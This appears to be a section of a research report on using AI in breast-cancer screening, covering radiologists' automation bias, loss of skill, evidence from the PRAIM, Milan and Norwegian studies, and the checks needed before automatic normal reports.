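Suppose software fails to mark 10% of cancers and a radiologist working alone misses 13%, which is about the average in Leibig and colleagues' German data. If the radiologist's errors were independent of the software's, only 1.3% of cancers (10% of 13%) would escape both, but the errors are connected in two ways.

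First, a cancer that is hard for software to detect is often hard for a person too. Second, a radiologist who sees the software's output may change his or her mind because of it. The chance that both miss a cancer is therefore:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(reader misses, given that AI missed and the reader saw its output)

Take 1,000 cancers, of which the software marks 900. The table shows what happens to the other 100 under three assumptions, the last two of which use the median sensitivities that Taib and colleagues measured:

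| Assumption about the 100 unmarked cancers | Found by the reader | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's errors are independent of the software's | 87 | 13 |
| Reader works alone, as in the first Nottingham round | 71 | 29 |
| Reader sees the AI output, as in the second round | 39 | 61 |

Multiplication gives 13 joint misses, and the experiment suggests 61. The step from 29 to 61 is the loss of 32 cancers that readers would have found without AI. (The step from 13 to 29 is less certain, because it compares German radiologists with British readers on a different set of mammograms.)

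To make up for the 32, readers must find 32 more of the 900 marked cancers, which would raise their sensitivity on those by about 3.6 percentage points. Whether they can do this depends on how many they would have found without AI. If they would have found 90%, they would have missed 90, and AI must help them find just over a third of those. If they would have found 97%, they would have missed only 27, so even finding all 900 would not make up for the 32.

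These numbers come from a small, enriched test set, so they illustrate the calculation and do not predict the loss in a screening programme.

### Deciding before seeing the AI output

People often suggest that radiologists commit to their own reading before they see the software's findings. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a paper mainly about checking computer code, summarises earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance.

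The Milan experiment found much less benefit in mammography. Pesapane's radiologists saw some wrong suggestions before deciding and others after an initial reading, first without heatmaps and later with them. AuntMinnieEurope reports how often a wrong suggestion swayed them:

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown before the reader decided | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
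| AI shown after an initial reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Without heatmaps, reading first prevented only four errors in 180. With samples this size, the true effect on the error rate could plausibly range from a reduction of about 12 percentage points to an increase of about eight. The comparison is also imperfect because an error in the second row means the reader abandoned a correct first impression, while the first row has no earlier impression to compare with.

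A first reading without AI would protect patients better if readers could not drop a suspicion solely because the software didn't mark it. A programme could require a colleague's opinion before a reader withdraws a suspicion recorded at that reading. The software's failure to mark an abnormality could then do little harm, provided that readers search as hard the first time as they would if they were not going to use AI afterwards. The rule would lead to more recalls, because it would make it harder for readers to drop false alarms. In Nottingham, readers with AI correctly dropped some of theirs on normal mammograms.

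Pesapane's group still recommends that radiologists do an unaided first read and record what they think. The record would also let a hospital count how often its radiologists give up correct findings.

### Hiding low scores and moving the threshold for marks

Another option is to hide low scores so that they cannot reassure anyone. This works only if the software also hides high scores until the reader has decided, because otherwise readers could infer from a blank screen that the score was low. Leibig and colleagues' decision referral avoids this problem for suspicious mammograms by showing a warning only when a radiologist is about to pass one as normal. No published experiment seems to have measured how many cancers readers recover when a programme hides or delays low scores. The nearest evidence is the small difference in Milan between seeing AI first and seeing it second.

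A lower threshold for marks would leave fewer cancers unmarked. If the software in the example marked 950 of the 1,000 cancers, and readers still lost 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the rest, the loss would be 16 cancers instead of 32. But the lower threshold would also add marks to many healthy women's mammograms and slow the reading. The loss of sensitivity on the remaining 50 cancers might also exceed 32 points, because a missing mark is stronger evidence of a normal breast when the software marks nearly every cancer. Testing the same software at two thresholds would show how these effects balance, but none of the reader experiments so far included such a test.

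### Showing confidence and error rates

After the 2023 mammography experiment, Thomas Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons (Imaging Technology News, 2023). His experiment did not test these possible safeguards.

Showing the probability may help with doubtful marks, but it seems unlikely to help with missed cancers. Software that marks nothing has usually given the whole image a low score, so the reader would see a reassuring number. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, adds that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Readers can also mistake a score of 87 for an 87% chance of cancer, which Pesapane warns it does not mean.

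Error rates for particular kinds of cancer, such as those that appear as faint calcium specks, would probably be more useful than a confidence figure, but this also needs testing.

### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

Heatmaps had the largest measured effect of any remedy in the Milan experiment, where they roughly halved both kinds of error. The least experienced radiologists gained most. When they saw a wrong suggestion first, they followed it 41.7% of the time without heatmaps and 20.0% with them.

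The reduction may be smaller in practice. The heatmap round came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice and gained some experience with the system. The statistical model, which adjusts for other differences, gives an odds ratio of 0.56 for suggestions seen first. That corresponds to a fall from 36.1% to about 24%, which is closer to a third than a half. The researchers also created the errors by changing the software's category. If the heatmaps still came from the unaltered model, they may have shown that the category was wrong. When software really misses a cancer, its heatmap probably won't highlight it either.

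Explanations can also make people rely on AI more. Liu and Gao cite research that found this, and other research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easy to check. The difference fits the idea that people defer to AI to save effort. An outline around a suspicious patch lets a radiologist compare the claim with the image. A citation a doctor has no time to read makes the claim seem more authoritative but no easier to check, which may be why cited sources misled so many physicians in the language-model experiment.

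Even explanations that readers can check don't always stop them from deferring to the software. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment could see which cells the software had detected, but still gave its estimate almost as much weight as their own. Pesapane, whose experiment found the benefit, advises trainees to treat a heatmap as a reason to look again, because it shows where the software found something but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

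### Training and feedback

The older evidence on training people to resist automation bias is discouraging. In a flight-simulator study published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues taught some participants about the bias, which reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Two-person crews also did no better than people working alone, which should concern anyone running a programme that relies on a second reader who has seen the same AI output. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that neither training nor instructions can prevent the bias.

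Pesapane's group proposes more specific training, in which radiologists study the software's typical failures and cases where they disagreed with it. This may work better than a general warning because radiologists would know where to look for errors. AuntMinnieEurope reports no measured results for this training.

Radiologists get slow and uneven feedback from daily work. If they recall a healthy woman because of a false mark, further tests usually show the mistake within weeks, but if they pass an unmarked cancer, they may not find out for years. Unmarked cancers are also rare. At the Norwegian detection rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about 32 women with cancer, and software that marks 90% of cancers would leave about three of those unmarked. Nobody can learn the software's weaknesses from three cases a year, so hospitals would have to pool their cases and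 show them to every reader. Pesapane suggests that radiologists write a one-line note whenever they disagree with the software, which would help to build such a collection.

### Accountability and the patient's file

People may also check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. In another of Skitka's simulator experiments, participants who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. But what they expect to justify matters. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker points out that a clinician who overrules AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that choice, so agreeing may feel safer.

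In 2023 Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested whether keeping the AI result in the patient's file adds to this pressure. Six radiologists read 90 chest radiographs and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The AI results were fake, and 12 were wrong. The researchers told the radiologists in one round that the file would keep the AI results, and in another that it would not:

| | No AI | AI result not kept | AI result kept |
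|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary follow-up when AI raised a false alarm | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed follow-up when AI wrongly gave a normal result | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Incorrect AI results raised unnecessary follow-up by nearly 35 percentage points, and deleting the result from the file lowered it by only 5.5. The difference in missed follow-up could have been due to chance, since only four of the cases were false negatives. Keeping the result on file therefore explains a small part of the problem, and deleting it would make it much harder for a hospital to investigate a missed cancer. In another round, the software outlined the area it marked as suspicious, and missed follow-up fell from 33.0% to 20.7% even though the result stayed on file.

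### Loss of skill

Automation bias makes a clinician worse on cases the AI gets wrong, while loss of skill makes the clinician worse even without AI, for example when the software breaks down. Loss of skill can also hide automation bias, because experimenters measure the bias against the reader's unaided performance. If the readers in the earlier example lost skill and found only 50 of the 100 unmarked cancers without AI, but still found 39 with it, the measured loss would shrink from 32 to 11, although patients would be no better off.

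The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would become cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to mark polyps. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network.

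That is a large fall, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the AI's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, one of the experts the Science Media Centre consulted, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. He also doubts that clinicians with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies done with AI, which is also below the earlier rate and supports his caution. Lost skill might explain part of that, but so might a heavier workload or different patients.

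Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, object to the study's interpretation. They argue that doctors who trust software to spot polyps may move their attention to other tasks, such as inspecting hard-to-see parts of the bowel. They consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

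Their reply also raises a problem for trials of AI. If regular use of AI makes doctors worse at working without it, the control group in a trial will do worse than doctors did before they had AI, and the AI will look better than it is. The unit in Córdoba had used AI support for a year before its trial began, so this could have affected the comparison there, although the published results don't show that it did.

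### The Norwegian follow-up

Pedersen and colleagues have since looked for the same effect in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
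| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps than before, five found more and two hardly changed, as one would expect from chance. The result does not rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise.

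The doctors in the Norwegian study had stopped using AI, whereas those in the Polish study worked without it on some patients while still using it on others. Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's authors, think the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary effect would matter to a screening programme that uses AI every day, because its readers would perform worst just after the software failed.

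Neither study involved radiology, and looking for polyps in moving video differs from reading a still image, but the possible harm is serious enough to monitor. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods of work with the software switched off. They report no measured benefit, but the audit would at least show whether performance had declined.

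### What trainees would lose

Trainees have no earlier skill to fall back on. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, and Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last. Almost none of it lasted once they allowed for differences between the doctors, so the software seems to have helped the trainees without teaching them much. In a letter published alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees who wait for the AI's marks may never learn to search systematically.

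Automatic normal reports would also take the ordinary examinations out of training. In Córdoba, a trainee who worked only from the retained reads would never have seen 19,917 of the 31,301 examinations. About 98% of the rest had no cancer, so the trainee would see plenty of healthy breasts, but only those the software had rated as doubtful or suspicious. The trainee might come to think of an unusual breast as typical. The trainee would also never see the low-scoring cancers, which are the ones a radiologist most needs to recognise when checking the software.

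Gitau makes a similar argument about bone marrow samples. If software takes over the routine ones, pathologists may no longer know the full range of cells well enough to notice its mistakes. The essay offers no data, and nobody has yet trained radiologists on a worklist without the easy cases and compared them with others.

Without waiting for that comparison, a teaching hospital could keep a random sample of low-scoring examinations on its trainees' worklists, or have trainees read old ones with known outcomes and no AI output on the screen. The old ones would be better for teaching about missed cancers, because the hospital could include many more such cases than a trainee would see in years of ordinary work.

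## Is it safer to keep a clinician on the low-risk reads?

Once a programme has set a rule-out threshold, it has to decide what happens to the examinations below it. A radiologist can read them with the AI result on the screen (sign-off), read them without seeing it (blind reading), or leave them to an automatic normal report. Sign-off looks like the obvious precaution, since a person who checks the software can catch some of its mistakes. The argument against it runs as follows:

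1. Disease is very rare in the low-risk region.
2. People search less carefully when software has told them that an examination is normal.
3. Sign-off therefore finds few cancers, but takes many hours and leads to unnecessary recalls.
4. A programme should therefore report these examinations automatically and spend the radiologists' time elsewhere.

The best test of this argument so far is the German PRAIM study, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. Software classed more than 260,000 of the study's mammograms as normal. Radiologists read them all, with the software's label on the screen for only some of them.

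### The "normal" tag and the safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Germany. Each could use either the ordinary software or a viewer from the company Vara, which had two AI features based on Leibig's decision referral.

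The first was a "normal" tag, which the software attached to the 56.7% of examinations it rated least suspicious. Radiologists saw the tag in the worklist before they opened the images.

The second, the safety net, applied to the 1.5% of examinations that the software rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read these without AI marks. If the radiologist called the mammogram normal, an alert outlined the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

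The researchers put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers submitted the report through Vara's viewer. In that group of 260,739 women, the safety net alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, recalled 541 women and found 204 cancers, including 61 carcinomas in situ. The paper claims that all 204 would otherwise have gone undetected. That claim may be too strong, because the other reader might have flagged some of them, but the 204 are about 12% of all cancers found in the group.

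Radiologists found far fewer cancers in the tagged examinations. Of the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group, 8,032 went to a consensus meeting and 1,905 led to a recall, and 20 of the recalled women had cancer. In one of these 20 cases, both radiologists could see the tag and overruled it, and the woman had a 9 mm invasive tumour.

Radiologists therefore found one cancer for every 11 alerts they saw, and one for every 15,500 reads of a tagged mammogram. (Vara funded PRAIM, helped to design it and write it up, and employed three of the authors.)

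### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

PRAIM did not assign women to groups at random. Radiologists chose which software to use for each examination, and many got into the habit of reading all the tagged mammograms in Vara's viewer, then switching to their ordinary software for the rest, which the researchers had not expected. They switched because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, a feature that helps with difficult cases, and because colleagues at a consensus meeting could easily see each other's annotations only if everyone had used the same software.

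This habit moved easy examinations into the AI group and difficult ones into the control group. The software had classed 59.4% of the AI group's mammograms as normal, compared with 53.3% of the control group's. Nearly all the cancers were in mammograms it had not classed as normal, so the AI group had fewer cancers to find. If AI had made no difference, the AI group would have had about 13% fewer detected cancers per woman than the control group.

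In fact, the AI group found slightly more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 6.0 in the control group. To correct for the habit, the PRAIM researchers estimated how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given its two readers and whether it had a tag, and gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group. After this adjustment, the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 and the control group 5.7, a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rates were nearly equal, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

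The adjustment can balance readers and tags, but not anything a radiologist noticed on the image before choosing the software. The researchers checked for remaining bias by repeating the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. The difference was only 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain.

### The three designs side by side

The software also scored the control group's mammograms, without showing the results in the readers' ordinary software. PRAIM therefore contains something close to a comparison of sign-off and blind reading in the low-risk region. The following figures are per 100,000 examinations that the software classed as normal, except in the last two rows:

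| | Sign-off (tag visible) | Blind reading (tag hidden) | Automatic normal report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to consensus | 5,190 | 5,090 | 0 |
| Women recalled | 1,230 | 1,080 | 0 |
| Cancers found | 13 | 23 | 0 |
| Reads per cancer found | 15,500 | 8,600 | – |
| Unnecessary recalls per cancer found | 94 | 45 | – |

Radiologists who could see the tag found 20 cancers. They would have found about 36 at the rate of the control group, who could not see it. Automation bias would explain the gap, but the counts are small, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 6% of the time.

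The table also uses raw counts, so the radiologists' habits could distort it. If a radiologist opened a tagged mammogram, saw something worrying and switched software to examine it properly, that would have helped move a cancer from the first column to the second. Other flaws make the tag's effect look too small. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two readers used Vara's viewer, so the other reader may have found some of the 20 cancers without seeing a tag. Some control-group readers had probably seen the tag in the worklist before they switched software.

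The difference in recalls is less reliable than the difference in cancers, because the AI group's raw recall rate was also higher than the control group's across all examinations, and the adjustment removed that difference.

### Testing the premises

Good evidence supports the premise that disease is rare in the low-risk region. In PRAIM, radiologists found one cancer per 5,800 examinations that the software classed as normal, compared with one per 70 among the others. These figures exclude interval cancers, on which the researchers had no data yet. But cancer was also rare among low-risk examinations in the Norwegian simulation by Bergan and colleagues, which did include interval cancers.

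The same Norwegian data show that a careful reader can do little here. Two radiologists working without AI had found 21 (a quarter) of the 85 known cancers in mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. The rest appeared before the next screen, and many were probably too faint to see at the time.

There is good indirect evidence that a "normal" label weakens the search. PRAIM's radiologists typically spent about half as long on an examination tagged normal as on an unclassified one. Some of that gap must come from the images, since the software tags the easy ones, and the study could not time reads in the control group. Rarity also encourages short searches. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on, so the reader decides when to stop searching. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search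 performance*, researchers think that people give up sooner when targets are rare, and eye tracking links more than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss to an incomplete search.

The rarity of cancer also affects readers who don't see the label, so the label causes only part of the problem. The difference between 13 and 23 cancers per 100,000 is the best available estimate of the label's effect, subject to the doubts above.

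Whether sign-off costs too much depends on how bad a missed cancer is. If one missed cancer is as bad as w unnecessary recalls, a reader's recall decisions do more good than harm when:

w × (cancers found) > (unnecessary recalls)

In PRAIM the break-even value of w is 94 for sign-off and 45 for blind reading. A programme that considers a missed cancer as bad as 50 unnecessary recalls would therefore narrowly favour blind reading over an automatic report, and an automatic report over sign-off. These values give no weight to the work of reading. If 50 reads count as much as one unnecessary recall, the break-even values rise to about 400 and 220, and either kind of reading becomes much harder to justify. At the Norwegian time allowances, radiologists spent about 440 hours on PRAIM's tagged examinations for each cancer found.

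PRAIM also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, instead of 17.6% more, and its recall rate would have been 15.0% lower than the control group's. However, the calculation removes only the 20 cancers that readers found with the tag available. If blind readers would have found 36, automatic reporting loses all 36 compared with blind reading, which is the best use of a human reader. The gain over the control group also comes largely from the safety net, which a programme can use while clinicians still read every examination.

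### Three replies

A clinician's check still finds cancers even when automation bias weakens it. In PRAIM, 45 women, 20 of them in the AI group, had a cancer diagnosed because somebody read a mammogram that the software had classified as normal. Automatic reports would have found none of these cancers, and even a radiologist who always deferred to the software would have done no worse. On detection alone, clinician sign-off is therefore at least as safe as automatic reporting at the same threshold. The case for automation has to rest on avoiding unnecessary recalls and freeing radiologists' time for other work.

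But a hospital that believes a radiologist is checking everything may raise the threshold and rule out more mammograms. In the American data from Bernstein and colleagues, 30 cancers that radiologists had caught fall below a threshold of 0.05, and 65 fall below 0.09. Suppose a hospital chooses 0.09 because it has sign-off, and the label causes radiologists to miss 45% of those 65, as the German counts would suggest. Even though radiologists read every mammogram, the hospital would miss 29 cancers, about as many as automatic reports would have missed at 0.05.

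Another reply is that clinicians notice things outside the software's task. A radiologist looking for cancer might see that the images belong to another patient, or that a lymph node looks enlarged for a reason other than breast cancer. PRAIM did not measure this. The argument is much stronger for chest radiographs, where dozens of conditions matter, than for mammograms. A programme can deal with some of these problems without having a radiologist read every image. For example, it could send every woman with a recorded symptom to a radiologist, whatever score the software gives her.

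The last reply is that a person can tell when the system has broken, which is true of large failures. If a faulty update made the software tag examinations "normal" at random, about six in every 1,000 tagged examinations would show cancer. A radiologist who read 100 of them a day would see a cancer roughly every other day and would probably become suspicious within a week or two.

Nobody would notice a smaller failure. If the update doubled the rate of detectable cancers in the pile, from one in 5,800 to one in 2,900, a radiologist who reads 3,000 tagged mammograms a year would find one cancer a year instead of one every two years. The programme could detect a large failure without reading the whole pile. A random sample of 1,000 tagged mammograms, read blind, would contain about six cancers after the random tagging and most likely none before it.

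The replies support some human reading of low-scoring mammograms but give little support to sign-off in particular. A blind reader is more likely to find the missed cancers and notice a fault. If a programme can't provide blind reading for every low-risk examination, blind reading of a sample and automatic reports for the rest seem more useful than having radiologists sign off every one with the AI's result already on the screen.

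### When AI should decide alone

Economists have studied this choice more generally. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ask which cases an AI system should decide by itself and what people should see when they decide the others.

In their model, the AI system gives each case a probability x that the answer is "yes", and these probabilities are accurate on average. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If a person sees x and then decides, he or she is right with probability V(x). The AI should decide alone when:

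max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

This condition holds only if people make mistakes when they combine the AI's probability with their own knowledge, because someone who combined the two perfectly would never do worse than the AI.

To measure V, the economists asked 1,501 members of the public to judge 30 statements each as true or false. Everyone saw the probability that GPT-4o, a leading language model in 2024, gave to each statement being true, and could look things up. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI. When the AI was unsure, at x = 0.5, people were right 62% of the time and the AI 50%. When the AI was more confident, with x below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than the AI.

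In a second experiment, about 2,000 new participants worked under five different arrangements:

| Cases the AI decides alone | What people see on the other cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Confident ones | AI probability | 74.9% |
| Confident ones | No AI output for the individual case | 74.7% |
| None | AI probability | 72.3% |
| None | One of three broad AI probability levels | 72.5% |
| None | No AI output for the individual case | 68.9% |

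Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about beat giving everyone assistance by 2.6 percentage points. Once the AI was deciding those cases, showing people its output on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

People put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure. But this did little damage. The main problem was that people trusted their own information too much and overruled the AI when it was right.

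An earlier experiment with radiologists led to similar advice. In the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz conclude that it is best to give each case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI, unless radiologists can get better at combining the AI's assessments with their own.

The fact-checking result does not carry over directly to screening. The participants were not experts, and about 65% of the statements were true, whereas cancer is present in well under 1% of mammograms. Agarwal and colleagues also counted both kinds of error equally. By that measure, a programme could do best by calling every woman normal, which would be right more than 99% of the time. Their method would also let a programme give a missed cancer more weight, as in the break-even calculation above, and the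 answer would then depend on w again.

PRAIM still gives reason for caution about clinician sign-off. Its radiologists may have trusted the software too little on some mammograms it tagged as normal and too much on others. They recalled 1,885 healthy women whose mammograms had been correctly tagged, and they may also have missed cancers that they would have caught without the tag.

### Are the retained reads better or worse?

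The case for automatic reports also depends on radiologists reading the remaining examinations at least as well as before. Those examinations contain a higher proportion of cancers. In PRAIM, removing the tagged mammograms would have raised radiologists' cancer detection rate from 6.2 to 14.2 per 1,000 examinations.

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half the images, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found the same effect in a working clinic. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% of the same cancers when half the cases were cancers.

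Rule-out changes the proportion of cancers far less than that experiment did, because even a generous threshold leaves a worklist in which nearly everyone is healthy. At a threshold of 0.05 in Bernstein and colleagues' data, the share of examinations with cancer rises from 0.76% to 1.11%. In the laboratory, raising the share from 1% to 10% cut misses by 14 percentage points. If the effect is proportional on a logarithmic scale, the smaller rise to 1.11% would cut misses by two to three points, from about 30% to a little under 28%. Radiologists would then find about 8% of the cancers they used to miss. They would need to find 23% to make up for the cancers that rule-out misses, and the paper's main scenario assumes 30%.

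This estimate is crude because it applies results from simple laboratory images to mammograms and leaves out any benefit from a shorter worklist. But it suggests that the change in prevalence alone is unlikely to offset the cases missed by rule-out at that threshold.

Radiologists who know that AI selected the cases may also find more cancers or, as Bernstein and colleagues warn, recall more healthy women. These effects are easy to confuse because a radiologist who just recalls women more readily will also find a few more cancers. Checking how many of the extra recalls lead to a cancer diagnosis can distinguish them.

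The American ASSURE study gives some idea of the answer. In *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026) compared 370,692 examinations from before an AI system was introduced with 208,891 from afterwards. With the system in place, one radiologist read each mammogram with the help of the AI's marks. If the software rated an examination as suspicious but the radiologist had not recalled the woman, a breast specialist reviewed it. The specialists reviewed 16,763 examinations, or 8% of the later group, and knew why they had received them. If they agreed with the software, they told the first radiologist, who made the final decision.

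Cancer detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000, and the recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%, or roughly 1,250 extra recalls and 207 extra cancers detected. About one in six of the extra recalls found a cancer, compared with one in 23 recalls before, so the radiologists had not just become quicker to recall. However, the study compared two periods, and its results don't separate the effect of the specialist review from that of the AI marks. Most of its authors worked for DeepHealth, which makes the software.

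The AI in ASSURE did not rule out any cases, so radiologists still had a full worklist. Radiologists in Córdoba had a shorter one, and recalls rose there too, but they also saw AI marks. PRAIM comes closer to isolating the effect of knowing that AI had selected a case, because radiologists using Vara's viewer could tell which mammograms lacked a "normal" tag but saw no marks until they had made a decision. They recalled 9.2% of the women with untagged mammograms, against 7.0% in the control group, and found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 of these examinations, against 12.5. The proportional increase was slightly larger for recalls than for cancers, which would be consistent with radiologists becoming somewhat quicker to recall. But these figures are unadjusted, and after adjustment the overall recall rate was no higher in the AI group than in the control group.

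## What must be checked before and during automatic reporting?

If radiologists no longer read low-scoring mammograms, a screening programme can't tell from its own readings which of them show cancer. In Córdoba, the 11 cancers among the 19,917 examinations that Transpara had cleared are known only because two radiologists read them all. If the unit had issued automatic normal reports, it would have recorded 19,917 normal results and no errors. A hospital therefore has to do most of its checking before it starts automatic reporting, while clinicians still read everything, and it needs other sources of information afterwards.

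### Before the first automatic report

Britain's Royal College of Radiologists (2024) sets out five steps for introducing any imaging AI, in this order: independent validation, a search for hazards, a trial in "shadow mode", staff training and continuous monitoring. Before these steps, automatic reporting also needs a written statement of which examinations the software may clear.

The scope should exclude women with a recorded symptom, breast implants or a previous breast cancer, and any poor-quality images. In the London trial by Kelly and colleagues, the software also rejected examinations with missing or extra views and images below a minimum size. After all exclusions, 9,266 of 10,878 cases remained, so about 15% of the women would still have needed ordinary reading. One exclusion covered mammograms that the first reader had marked for repeat imaging. Automatic reporting has no first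 reader, so the radiographer or a separate program has to judge image quality. If the hospital cannot tell whether an examination is within scope, a clinician should read it.

The scope should also name the scanner models and software versions on which the hospital has tested the system, because a threshold that works on one machine can fail on another. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* reports a test of a commercial system, Mia, on 55,916 past examinations from the screening service in Aberdeen. At the threshold its developer had set, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the radiologists had recalled 5.0%. The developer had tested Mia on an older machine from the same manufacturer, but not on the model in Aberdeen. Recalibrating it on 16,204 local examinations lowered its recall rate to 13.0%. The researchers doubt that many centres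 have enough data or expertise to do this themselves.

### The silent trial

The next step is a silent trial, in which the system runs on the hospital's live examinations but its output is hidden, as in the chest radiograph trial by Storey and colleagues. *STEP* (2026), a paper on running such trials in pathology, specifies a "frozen" system, which nobody changes during the trial. Besides testing accuracy, the trial can show that images arrive late or incomplete, that the exclusions do not work, or that scores differ from those on the old images.

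Kelly and colleagues found a problem of the last kind within two weeks. They had set their thresholds on images from about 2016 and deployed the system in late 2023. At one service, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first reader. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. The problem affected no patients, and the researchers reset the thresholds.

Silent trials also make approval easier. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS trial that governance teams could approve as a service evaluation because nothing changed for patients. The trial team then used the results to prepare the safety documents for live use.

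The silent trial is also the last chance to count the software's misses directly before automatic reporting begins, because clinicians still read every examination in the low-risk region. Most silent trials are too short for this. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers*, ran Mia silently for eight months in South Birmingham, where radiologists found 78 cancers. In Córdoba, 5.6% of the cancers that standard reading found were in the low-risk region. At that share, a trial with 78 cancers would include about four misses, too few to distinguish an acceptable threshold from one that misses twice as many.

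A review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries (*STEP*), but no formal guidance on how to conduct them (*Clinical AI Beyond Development*). Project CANAIRI is now writing guidance, and its leader, Associate Professor McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory (University of Adelaide, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*).

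A successful silent trial is not enough on its own to decide whether to go live. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes that each step have acceptance criteria fixed in advance, named clinical and technical owners, and a rollback procedure. Fixing the criteria in advance matters because a hospital that has spent a year preparing will be tempted to accept a disappointing result.

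### Checking each scanner and group of women

A good overall result can hide a bad one on a particular machine. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from the Swiss canton of St Gallen. It scored each one from 0 to 100, and the researchers flagged those at 23 or above. The results below that threshold varied widely between the three scanner models:

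| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Examinations below the threshold | 76.5% | 77.3% | 95.0% |
| Screen-detected cancers below the threshold | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |
| Examinations below the threshold per cancer | about 4,500 | about 2,000 | about 460 |

If the programme had cleared every exam that scored below 23, women screened on the Philips machines would have been about ten times as likely to have a cancer missed as those screened on the Siemens machines. The software's developer had trained it mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, according to one of the company's executives. Setting a separate threshold for each machine model helped, but the software still failed to flag eight of the 33 cancers on the Philips machines. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using AI on some machines.

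Hospitals should also check results by age, ethnicity and breast density, because the AI may perform worst in a group they don't expect. Fatty breasts are usually the easiest to read, but in the Norwegian data from Bergan and colleagues, Transpara gave a score of 1 to 7 to seven of the 81 screen-detected cancers in the fattiest breasts (8.6%) and to none of the 38 in the densest. Although the counts are small, a programme that checked only dense breasts would have missed this pattern.

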